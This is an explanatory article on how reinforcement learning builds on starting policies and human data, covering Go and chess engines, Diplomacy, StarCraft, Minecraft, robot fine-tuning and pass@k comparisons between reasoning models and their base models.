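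Master departed from human openings before Zero existed. In an April post, DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo's habit of playing the 3-3 invasion very early and its new variation of a complicated sequence known as the Magic Sword. In Lin (2017), *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof*, a reviewer for the European Go Federation writes that players would once have ridiculed such an early invasion because it gives the opponent so much influence over the rest of the board. By then, professionals were copying it. Starting from a human policy therefore did not prevent Master from overturning a firmly held human judgement.

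The two programs kept different styles. According to a contributor to the forum thread *AlphaGo joseki (Zero and Master)*, Zero opened mostly on the 4-4 points, which are on the fourth line from the two nearest edges, and played none of the neighbouring 3-4 points in its published games against Master. Master tended to play on the 3-4 points and then add a second stone to enclose the corner. The selection claim predicts this difference if the openings are about equally good. But the games are few, the programs also had different input features, and another run from a random start might have developed other preferences.

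### Chess, and what humans learned from the programs

AlphaZero applied the same method to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In chess, it passed Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, after four hours of training with 5,000 specialised processors generating games. It then won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the rest. In Go, it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40, though not the much stronger 40-day version.

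Silver, Hubert and colleagues found that AlphaZero had frequently played each of the 12 most popular human chess openings at some point in its training. Random play would also produce the shortest of these occasionally. The Caro-Kann Defence takes one move by each player, and each player has 20 possible first moves, so it would appear about once in 400 random games. Frequent use of a short opening is therefore better evidence that its moves are good than the fact that it appeared at all. The researchers also made AlphaZero play Stockfish from each opening, and over 1,200 games it won 290 and lost 24. It could therefore play human openings well, including those it had come to use less often itself.

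McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied the order in which human chess concepts appeared in the network. They saved versions of the network throughout training and fitted simple linear models, called probes, to predict these concepts from its internal activity. The relative value of the pieces became predictable early, while subtler concepts such as king safety and mobility took longer. A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that it uses the information to choose moves.

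"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" also compares how opening moves changed during training and over the history of human play. For about the first 25,000 training steps, the network gave all first moves similar probabilities. It then quickly shifted most of the probability to a few, including moving the king's pawn forward two squares. In early recorded human games, players overwhelmingly began with the king's pawn, and other first moves became common over the following centuries. AlphaZero and human players came to favour several of the same moves after starting from nearly opposite distributions.

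In other respects, the program's play went beyond human theory. In a December 2018 post, DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had found common human ideas about openings, king safety and pawn structure on its own and had also developed new strategies. Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach some of these to people. They searched the network's internal activity for patterns associated with its choice of moves, then kept those that human games explained poorly and that another version of the network could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters attempted puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions to similar puzzles, and then attempted new ones, on which all four did better. With so few players, some of the gain could have come from practice, but the result suggests that people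 can learn at least some of the new ideas when shown them.

Professional Go showed the effect on a larger scale. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong Go program to rate more than 5.8 million moves played by professionals between 1950 and 2021. Move quality had changed little for decades but rose markedly after AlphaGo appeared. Players also chose moves without precedent in the record more often, and those moves were better than earlier novelties had been. The study may overstate the gain, because a program tends to give high ratings to moves copied from a similar program. Still, the new moves had always been legal. Professionals had rarely played them, despite generations of competition and strong incentives to win, because their training and shared theory made such moves very unlikely.

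### Positions that self-play seldom visits

Self-play has a similar weakness because a program learns most about the positions its own policy reaches. If it wrongly rates an opening as bad, it avoids the opening and collects few games that could correct the mistake. Random noise often corrects a single misjudged move, but it is less effective when the value of an opening depends on an unlikely move much later.

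KataGo, an open-source Go engine that David Wu first released in 2019, had a blind spot in the flying dagger, an extremely complicated corner sequence that players associate with the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. Its network gave a critical move so little probability that the search tended to miss it, and ordinary self-play didn't correct this. The developers fixed the problem by starting some training games from positions in the sequence that came from outside self-play. The program still had to find good moves from those positions, but it no longer had to reach them on its own.

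Wu had used the same approach for one of the hardest classical Go problems, number 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, an 18th-century collection. *Updates and a New Run*, a blog post from Jane Street, the trading firm where he worked, says that about 70% of the training games began from positions in the problem. One-sixth of these started from the initial position, and the rest from positions in earlier human solutions and in lines that the program had preferred in the first days of training. The other 30% were ordinary games, which kept the program effective at normal play. Human knowledge helped choose where the program practised, but the program didn't have to imitate the human moves.

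*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2023) exposed a more serious gap. The researchers trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the opponent. The opponent let KataGo build a ring of connected stones around one of the opponent's own groups, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and used it to beat KataGo without computer help during the games. The attack also worked against other Go programs without further training.

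Such rings seldom arise in normal strong play, so self-play gave KataGo little training on them. Starting from human games would probably not have solved the problem, because the rings are rare there too. The amateurs could work out from the general rules of capture that the stones were in danger, whereas KataGo's evaluation failed to generalise to these positions.

KataGo's developers added positions with such rings to its training, which helped only partly. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested that defence and two others: repeatedly training the program against new attackers, and replacing its convolutional network, which processes the board in small local patches, with another architecture. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three, mostly with new variants of the ring. So besides having seen too few examples,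 the program fails to learn a rule that covers the ones it hasn't seen.

### Diplomacy and human conventions

Go and chess have two players with directly opposed interests. In such games, a perfect strategy guarantees at least a certain result on average against any opponent, however that opponent learned to play. Games with more players don't have this guarantee. In driving, for instance, keeping left and keeping right both work if everyone does the same, but a driver who has only practised with people who keep left will do badly among people who keep right.

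Diplomacy is a board game in which seven powers fight over Europe and usually need one another's support to advance. Players submit their orders simultaneously, and in the "no-press" version they can signal cooperation only through their moves. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin et al., 2021) trained an agent called DORA without human data. A turn can have more than $10^{20}$ possible combinations of orders, so a random policy rarely tries the useful ones, unlike in Go. DORA therefore used a network to propose a small set of orders and added promising new ones during training.

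In a two-player version of Diplomacy, training from scratch produced superhuman play. In the seven-player game, DORA learned a strategy incompatible with those of agents that had started from human games. A lone agent of either kind did poorly among six of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues took this as strong evidence that Diplomacy has several stable ways to play, and that self-play alone may not lead to the one humans use. The selection claim has practical consequences here, because conventions may be equally good among agents that share them but fail with partners who don't. Better exploration wouldn't solve this, because DORA's training doesn't reward adopting human conventions in particular.

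In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) then used human games to keep the agent's behaviour compatible with people. They trained an imitation policy on human games and penalised the agent for moving away from it. The resulting policy has the form of the KL-penalised optimum, with the imitation policy in place of the starting policy and the expected score from a set of orders as the reward. They varied the strength of the penalty during self-play so that the agent learned to respond both to very human-like partners and to stronger, less conventional ones. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II, also used human games during reinforcement learning.

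Two versions of the Diplomacy agent Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Both scored higher on average than every human who played more than two games. The human data helped the agent predict what its partners were likely to do, which greater playing strength could not replace. Human data had no such use in the match between Master and Zero.

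## Ablations: game agents and robots started from demonstrations

In many video games and robot tasks, random play almost never earns a reward, whereas in Go it always produces a winner. To collect a wooden log in Minecraft, a player holds down the attack key for three seconds, or 60 consecutive steps for a program that acts 20 times a second. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, put a random policy's chance of doing this at one in $2^{60}$, or about one in $10^{18}$. If the policy has learned from recorded play to hold the key with 99% probability at each step, it succeeds 55% of the time. Even at 90%, it succeeds about once in 550 attempts, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to start. So demonstrations can help a lot even when the policy imitates them badly.

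When a trained agent does something new, the behaviour may be a rare variant that the starting policy occasionally produced, or a new composition that joins familiar pieces in a way the starting policy practically never did. Reward can reinforce a rare variant directly, but a new composition usually needs extra help, such as rewards for the intermediate steps.

### Human replays in AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and control them in real time. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game. There are about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, and a game takes thousands of steps.

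New strategies can be hard to find, as well as wins. Suppose a policy has learned to fight well with ground units. If it builds aircraft instead, it will lose more often, because it hasn't yet learned to control them. Training then makes it less likely to build aircraft, so it may never get the practice that would make them worthwhile.

AlphaStar's developers used human replays in three ways:

1. As the starting policy. A network learned to imitate 971,000 replays by roughly the top 22% of players, and then 16,000 games won by much stronger ones.
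2. As a KL penalty. The imitation policy served as the reference policy throughout reinforcement learning.
3. As a build-order target. The training program drew a strategy from a human game, described by the first 20 units and buildings and by everything the player had built or researched. The agent often earned extra reward for following it, so it practised human strategies that it might otherwise have dropped.

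An ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes, measured the effect on playing strength:

| Use of human replays | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the KL penalty and build-order target | 1,540 |

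On this scale, a program that never acts has a rating of 0 and the game's own "very easy" opponent has 418. Without human data, AlphaStar was far weaker than that opponent. Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy added only 84 points to imitation alone, enough to win about 62% of games against it. Adding the KL penalty, which kept the agent close to the imitation policy during training, gained another 380 points, enough to win about 90% of games against the agent trained without it.

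The penalty may have helped by preserving strategies until the agent could use them well, or by keeping its play robust against human-like opponents. The ablation can't separate these effects. It also covered only one map and one match-up, with $10^{10}$ training steps per run, so it shows that learning without human data was very slow but doesn't establish that it would always fail.

The full system also trained "exploiter" agents to find weaknesses in the main agents. Vinyals and colleagues periodically reset many of the exploiters to the imitation policy, so they started again from human strategies. In a separate ablation, adding exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824, though some of that gain would presumably have come without the resets.

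AlphaStar's imitation policy ranked above 84% of human players, and after 44 days of training the agent ranked above 99.8%. The imitation policy could already build every kind of unit and varied its strategy from game to game, so many of the later strategies were probably variants it already played, which training made more common and improved. Elo ratings can't confirm this, because they measure how well an agent plays, not how often its starting policy used the same strategies.

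### Three starting policies in Minecraft

Baker and colleagues compared starting policies more directly. They wanted to train a policy on online videos of Minecraft, which show the screen but not the keys the player pressed. So they paid people to play while a program recorded their actions, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network that infers an action from the frames before and after it. They used this network to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a policy to imitate the labelled play. The policy could chop down trees but made a crafting table only 0.19 times per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players.

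They then trained a smaller version of this policy by reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe within 10 minutes. A skilled person usually needs more than 20 minutes. The agent earned a reward for each item needed along the way. Each main run lasted about 1.3 million games.

| Starting policy | What the agent learned to obtain | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | occasional sticks from breaking leaves | almost none |
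| Imitation of general play | everything up to iron ore and furnaces | about 13 |
| The same, then imitation of early-game videos | diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games | about 25 |
| The same, without a KL penalty | logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables | stalled after 100,000 games |

The agent that started from general play got stuck at smelting iron ore into iron in a furnace. It had the materials, and its training videos included players using furnaces, but Baker and colleagues think its chance of smelting anything was too low for it to earn the reward.

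A further round of imitation, on early-game videos, got past the obstacle. These videos were a subset of the original ones, so they contained no new information. Baker and colleagues saw no new behaviours after this round, only existing ones performed more often. Reinforcement learning from the resulting policy produced iron pickaxes in over 80% of games and diamonds in almost 20%. People given the same goal managed 57% and 15%, although they made a diamond pickaxe more often than the policy did, in 12% of games. With the reward unchanged, making existing behaviours more frequent in the starting policy changed what training could find.

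A starting policy that looks more capable can lead to worse results after reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues also trained a policy to imitate paid players who had ten minutes to build a house. This policy made 213 times as many crafting tables as the original policy and could make stone tools, which the early-game policy couldn't. But in preliminary experiments, reinforcement learning did worse from the house-building policy than from the early-game one. Perhaps the house-building data made the policy less likely to use skills needed later, such as mining.

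The run without a KL penalty failed for a related reason. While the agent was learning to collect logs, nothing rewarded the skills it would need later, so it probably lost them before they could lead to any reward. The penalty kept those skills available, which allowed the agent to discover more, although such penalties are usually thought to restrict what training can reach.

The policy had not previously combined the steps to a diamond pickaxe into a complete route, though the people in the videos presumably had. Rewards for intermediate items made the route learnable because the agent only had to find the next step from where it already was. Rewarding the next step makes no difference if that step is too rare, as with the furnace.

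### Diamonds without human data

Baker and colleagues described such tasks as impossible to learn from scratch by reinforcement learning. DreamerV3, a program from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, later collected diamonds without demonstrations (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*). It learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and trains its policy on imagined continuations of situations it has met. It can therefore learn much about the game from stretches of play that bring no reward, and practise many times from a situation it reached only once. But it still has to find an item in the real game before it can learn to predict the reward for that item.

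The preprint *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that all ten training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. At the end of training, however, the agents found a diamond in only 0.4% of games.

This result doesn't contradict Baker and colleagues, because the two programs faced different tasks:

| | Video PreTraining | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | diamond pickaxe | diamond |
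| Time limit | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Crafting | dragging items with a mouse | a single action |
| Breaking blocks | holding the attack key, as people do | a modified rule that avoids long key presses |
| Steps of reinforcement learning | about 14 billion | 100 million |

The change to block breaking matters most when training starts from a random policy. Hafner and colleagues adopted it because a policy that acts partly at random would struggle to keep a key pressed for long. In effect, the change removed the one-in-$10^{18}$ problem that Baker and colleagues solved with human videos.

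In DreamerV3's environment, Proximal Policy Optimization also started from scratch and averaged 5.1 points, with one point for each of 12 items leading up to the diamond. Baker and colleagues used a related algorithm with far more experience, but their random start earned almost nothing. The easier controls therefore probably explain most of the progress on the early items, but they can't explain the diamond, which three other algorithms failed to find in the same environment. DreamerV3 averaged 9.1 points, and its learning method accounts for the difference from Proximal Policy Optimization.

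DreamerV3's route to the diamond is the clearest example in these experiments of training combining actions into a new sequence. Its starting policy wasn't shaped by human demonstrations, so training had to assemble the whole route from individual actions. The 12 rewards still served as a curriculum, and the program made at least 1% of its choices uniformly at random, so no action's probability could fall to zero.

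Its successor, Dreamer 4, used human data again. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), it was the first agent to get diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. It used 100 times less data than Baker and colleagues' imitation agent and performed much better. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview that now covers Dreamer 4, explains that the policy first imitates human play and then practises inside the world model. The world model learns how the game works from the same human recordings, so they influence both the starting policy and the situations in which it can practise.

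### From recorded data to live practice

A robot can't practise for 14 billion steps. Real attempts take time and wear out equipment, so developers often train on recorded data first and let the robot practise afterwards. Many of their methods learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. A value function can learn from anybody's attempts, including successes that the current policy would never produce. This weakens the dependence on the starting policy, but the switch to live practice causes a problem of its own:

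1. During training on recordings, the method updates each value using the reward that followed and its own estimate for the next state. Errors can therefore spread from one estimate to another.
2. The recordings can't correct the estimate for an action nobody took. A policy that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick overestimates, so some methods deliberately push the values of unrecorded actions down.
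3. Live practice then produces real rewards for new actions, while many of the old estimates are still too low.
4. A mediocre new action can now look better than a good old one. Training shifts the policy towards it, and performance falls until further practice corrects the estimates.

Suppose the trained policy earns 0.8 on average, but its estimated value is only 0.2. The robot tries a clumsier action that earns 0.4. The update favours that action, and the robot's average reward drops from 0.8 towards 0.4.

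Several methods deal with this in different ways:

- AWAC (2020) trains the policy to imitate actions already in its data, with more weight on those that have a high estimated advantage. The policy doesn't search for untried actions with high estimates, so overestimates do less harm.
- Cal-QL (2023) prevents the estimates from falling below the value of a reference policy, typically the one that produced the recordings. If that value is 0.7 in the example, the new action's 0.4 no longer looks attractive.
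- RLPD (2023) skips the separate training on recordings. It starts with a random policy and draws half of each training batch from recorded data and half from live practice. It also normalises the layers of the value network to restrain extreme estimates.
- WSRL (2024) keeps the trained policy and value function but discards the recordings. Before any updates, the trained policy acts without changing for 5,000 steps, and the method begins live training with the data this produces.

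RLPD shows that demonstrations can help without shaping the starting policy. The policy starts out random and rarely succeeds by itself, but the value function can still learn from the successes recorded in the demonstrations. An on-policy method has no equivalent way to use those successes.

WSRL's short warm-up works partly because it gives the value function data on how the trained policy behaves on the new task, before further training changes that policy. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) replaced the warm-up data with the same amount of data from the original recordings, 5,000 randomly chosen steps. This worked less well, perhaps because many of those steps had little to do with the task.

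### Imitation that is too narrow

These methods all take the recorded behaviour as given. In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) instead ask how to imitate demonstrations so that later reinforcement learning has a better starting policy. Ordinary behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, fits the recorded actions as closely as possible. When the policy is a table of states and actions, it sets the probability of each action in a state to the fraction of recorded visits to that state on which the demonstrator chose that action.

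Suppose the demonstrator uses a certain action 5% of the time in some state, and the recordings contain 20 visits to that state. There is a 36% chance that the recordings never show the action there, in which case the cloned policy gives it a probability of exactly zero. If success depends on that action, practice with the cloned policy will never find it. The support claim is literally true in this case, although a neural network would usually make the action extremely rare rather than impossible.

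Adding random noise everywhere would restore the missing action, but it would also make the policy worse in states where the recordings leave little doubt about what to do, so the noise has to be small. Wagenmaker and colleagues add variety mainly in states with few recorded visits. With 10 possible actions, their rule adds one imaginary observation of each, so an action never taken in 20 visits to a state gets a probability of 1/30, and one never taken in 2,000 visits gets only 1/2,010. They then mix this policy with the ordinary clone, giving the new policy a weight of at most 10% in this example. They prove that the mixture keeps the clone's performance guarantee and comes close to the best coverage that any policy with that guarantee can have.

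Counting doesn't work for robots because their actions are continuous. The practical version trains several networks on different random resamples of the demonstrations and measures how much their predictions disagree in each state. It then adds noise to the recorded actions in proportion to that disagreement and trains the policy on the noisy actions.

One of their tests is almost a direct measurement of coverage. They ran each policy on a simulated robot arm 1,000 or 2,000 times and trained a value function on the results. The arm then sampled several actions from the unchanged policy at each step and performed the one with the highest value. These are the success rates, in percent:

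| Task | Practice attempts | Ordinary cloning | Cloning with noise not based on uncertainty | Posterior cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 1,000 | 59.4 | 61.5 | 74.2 |
| Lift a block | 2,000 | 68.1 | 76.1 | 81.3 |
| Move a can | 1,000 | 70.3 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
| Move a can | 2,000 | 76.9 | 82.4 | 84.5 |
| Fit a square nut | 1,000 | 44.8 | 48.1 | 52.4 |
| Fit a square nut | 2,000 | 54.4 | 54.2 | 56.8 |

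Posterior cloning beat ordinary cloning in every row. With 1,000 attempts, it did better at lifting the block than ordinary cloning with 2,000, and nearly as well on the other two tasks. The evidence that placing the noise carefully helps is weaker. On the can task, the other kind of noise gave most of the benefit, and the differences on the nut task after 2,000 attempts were within the reported uncertainty.

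Wagenmaker and colleagues report that the gains came with no loss in performance before practice. They also report better results with two other reinforcement learning methods and on a real robot arm. Like the Minecraft comparison, this suggests that developers shouldn't choose a starting policy by its initial success rate alone. The useful new behaviour in this test consisted of rare variants, because the value function could only choose among actions the policy had already sampled.

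### Vision-language-action models

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Most learn first from images and text, then from robot demonstrations. In 2025, several groups began to train them further with reinforcement learning, often with the same algorithms used to train language models. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists work that uses Proximal Policy Optimization and variants of GRPO. It also cites a comparison in which reinforcement learning did better than supervised fine-tuning with objects, textures and environments that the robot hadn't seen.

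When every attempt fails, GRPO learns nothing from a reward for completion, so some researchers reward progress towards the goal instead. Others alternate reinforcement learning with more imitation. But *Pure Vision Language Action (VLA) Models* (2025), a survey, describes SimpleVLA-RL as training from only one demonstration trajectory, with a reward of 0 or 1.

The policies tend to become faster and less varied. *VLA-RL* (2025) reports that successful training gradually shortened the robot's attempts and that its actions became less random. Some attempts are quicker than others by chance, and training seems to make these rare quick ones common. On-policy training also narrows learning inside the network. Some of these models produce a movement by refining random noise in steps. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that imitation trains the network at every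 noise level, whereas on-policy training covers only the levels that occur while the robot is acting.

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, uses a method that looks more like supervised learning. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes how a value function judges whether each recorded action had a better or worse result than expected. The policy learns to predict the action together with this label, and the developers then ask it for actions labelled as good. By Bayes' rule,

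$$\pi(a\mid s,\text{good}) = \pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{good}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{good}\mid s)}.$$

If 30% of the actions in some state count as good, asking the policy for a good action can raise the probability of any one of them by a factor of at most 3.3, so a probability of one in 1,000 can rise to only about one in 300. Giving the "good" label more influence can strengthen the effect, but too much influence pushes the robot towards extreme, aggressive movements. The method also learns from human corrections, which can supply useful actions that the policy would hardly ever sample.

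With SimpleVLA-RL, a policy learned to push an object into place, a strategy absent from its demonstrations. The starting policy may still have pushed objects occasionally. An imperfect imitator sometimes misses its grip and shoves the object instead, and if the object ends up in the right place, a reward for the final result counts the shove as a full success. Pushing would then be a rare variant. If the starting policy practically never moved objects that way and training had to build the strategy from other movements, pushing would be a new composition. Counting successful pushes in several thousand attempts by the starting policy would help distinguish the two explanations.

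## Measurements: reasoning models against their base models

A language model can repeat a task several thousand times more easily than a robot can, so many groups have compared reward-trained reasoning models with the models they started from. They usually find that the trained model solves more problems in a single attempt, but that the base model catches up, and often moves ahead, when both get hundreds of attempts. Researchers disagree about what this implies for the discovery of new solutions.

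*DeepSeekMath* reported an early version of the result in 2024, comparing a model on two benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning. Training raised the accuracy of the most common answer among K attempts, but it didn't raise pass@K. The developers concluded that training had made correct answers more likely when those answers were already among the model's top candidates, without improving the model's fundamental abilities. They suspected their training set-up was partly responsible, and planned to try unfamiliar questions and more advanced sampling.

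### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the comparison on a much larger scale. They compared Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from school word problems to AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. They also tested programming and visual reasoning, using starting models that had already received some supervised training.

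Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. Most benchmarks used 128 attempts per problem, and the two smallest used 1,024. The trained model led at k = 1 on every mathematics benchmark, but the base model overtook it after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of 272 university-level problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points, or roughly 24 problems, at k = 128. Programming and visual reasoning showed the same pattern.

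The pass@k curves for a single problem can't cross, because the model with the higher success probability $p$ has the higher pass@k at every k. A crossing in the average therefore means that training raised $p$ on some problems and lowered it on others. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes this as polarisation, and *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) derives a limit on how many times the averaged curves can cross. In the histograms of Yue and colleagues, more problems had success rates near 100% after training, but more also had no successes at all. The mixture model of lost successes described earlier is one attempt to explain why.

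The sampling settings may exaggerate how far the trained model's pass@k falls below the base model's. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps the most likely next tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and discards the rest. If only two tokens are plausible and the temperature is applied first, as is usual, the less likely one is discarded whenever the model gives it a probability below about 15%. A trained model tends to have more concentrated token probabilities, so it loses more alternatives this way. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so reduced randomness explains only part of the difference.

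They also ran their own training on Qwen2.5-7B, using 2,000 olympiad-level problems, eight attempts per problem and no KL penalty. These are the results for GRPO, in percent:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
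| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On held-out problems, most of the drop in pass@256 came after most of the gain in pass@1. After 150 training steps, pass@256 had barely changed, and models trained with three of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared scored slightly above the base model. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six did. So even in this paper, the base model doesn't always score higher at k = 256.

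Drawing 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 during training raised pass@k slightly at large k, but not enough to match the base model. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This is surprising because a KL penalty preserved useful skills in StarCraft and Minecraft.

### Did the base model already have the solutions?

Beyond reporting the curves, Yue and colleagues argue that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. Some of their evidence is a comparison of which problems each model solved. On AIME24, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of programming problems, the trained model solved one new problem but no longer solved four that the base model had.

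They also measured perplexity, which shows how surprising a model finds a text:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens. On two AIME24 problems, the trained model's responses were about as predictable under the base model as the base model's own most predictable responses. This supports the view that training favours responses the base model already tends to write.

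But perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can obscure a single rare step on which a solution depends. If the probability of one crucial token in a 1,000-token solution with a perplexity of 1.2 falls from nearly 1 to one in a million, the whole solution becomes a million times less likely, yet its perplexity rises only to about 1.217. The test also covered only two problems.

Better, more direct evidence comes from Yue and colleagues, who read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in under 5% of attempts. Among school-level problems, 24 of the base model's 25 had at least one response with valid reasoning, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. For AIME24, the counts were five of six for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and four of six for the trained model. The base model could therefore reason its way to the answer on most of these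 problems, though it rarely did.

This leaves a lot of room for training to improve the model without finding new solutions. Yue and colleagues subtract the trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256 and call the difference the sampling efficiency gap. On the held-out olympiad problems, the gap was more than 40 points for all six algorithms, so the trained models still didn't reliably solve many problems that the base model could solve within 256 attempts. The base model's pass@256 isn't a strict limit on the trained model's pass@1, however, because training can also raise the success rate on problems that the base model failed 256 times.

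### The contrast with distillation

Distillation trains a model to reproduce another model's solutions. Yue and colleagues compared two descendants of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one trained by reinforcement learning and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. Only the distilled model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every k tested. They concluded that distillation can bring in reasoning patterns that the base model lacks.

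That result fits the theory, because supervised training can raise the probability of any response, however unlikely it was. But the two models trained from the same base also differed in their training data, and DeepSeek-R1 had learned through reinforcement learning. Its patterns were new to the student, but a larger model may be able to learn them through reinforcement learning.

Wu and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with supervised learning and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, DAPO scored 40.8% with one attempt and supervised learning scored 36.0%, but with 256 attempts DAPO scored 55.1% and supervised learning 66.9%. Across six benchmarks, supervised learning never reduced the number of problems solved within 256 attempts, while DAPO reduced it on four and increased it on two.

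### Solutions gained and lost

A base model and its trained version can have the same average score but solve different problems. In one comparison by Wu and colleagues, each model solved 12 logic problems, but only 10 were the same. They therefore classify every problem by whether each model solved it at least once. They call the set of problems a model solves that model's empirical support. Most of their comparisons allow between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts.

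Their trained models include two from *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), which had reported that reinforcement learning raised pass@k on a programming benchmark at every k from 8 to 64. With far more attempts and a wider range of problems, both models lost more solutions than they gained. The same was true of every trained model that Wu and colleagues tested, including one from ProRL, an unusually long training recipe. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts:

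| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither | Gained, share of problems the base failed | Lost, share of problems the base solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 | 5.7% | 6.8% |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 | 1.6% | 0.9% |
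| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| OLMo-2 1B, mathematics only, 256 attempts | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 | 12.2% | 12.0% |

If training had no effect, chance would produce about as many gains as losses. A split of 175 losses to 48 gains is far too uneven to be due to chance, but 23 to 16 could be. The net loss is therefore well established for some of these models and uncertain for others.

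Training looks less restrictive in percentages than in counts. These base models already solved most of the problems, so training could remove many more solutions than it could add. In four of the six rows, training was clearly more likely to solve a problem the base model had failed than to lose the solution to one it had solved. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a strong base model leaves little room for discovery, but their summary emphasises the counts.

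Results vary widely by task. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of problems in one attempt and the base model solved 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved all of them. On a leg-counting task, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the base model 40%. On three other tasks, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts. Depending on the task, training made solutions the base model could already produce easier to sample, lost some of them, or reached solutions the base model couldn't match within the sampling budget.

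Whether a problem counts as "gained" or "lost" depends on the number of attempts, because repeated failures can't show that a success rate is zero. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is 2.3% after 128 failures in a row, 1.2% after 256 and 0.3% after 1,024. With more attempts, the base model might solve a "gained" problem, and the trained model might solve a "lost" one.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

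A grader that checks only the final answer also accepts lucky guesses, which become more likely with more attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Uniform random guessing would hit the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time, and in 8,192 attempts almost always. Models don't guess uniformly, but a high pass@k on AIME could still be partly due to luck.

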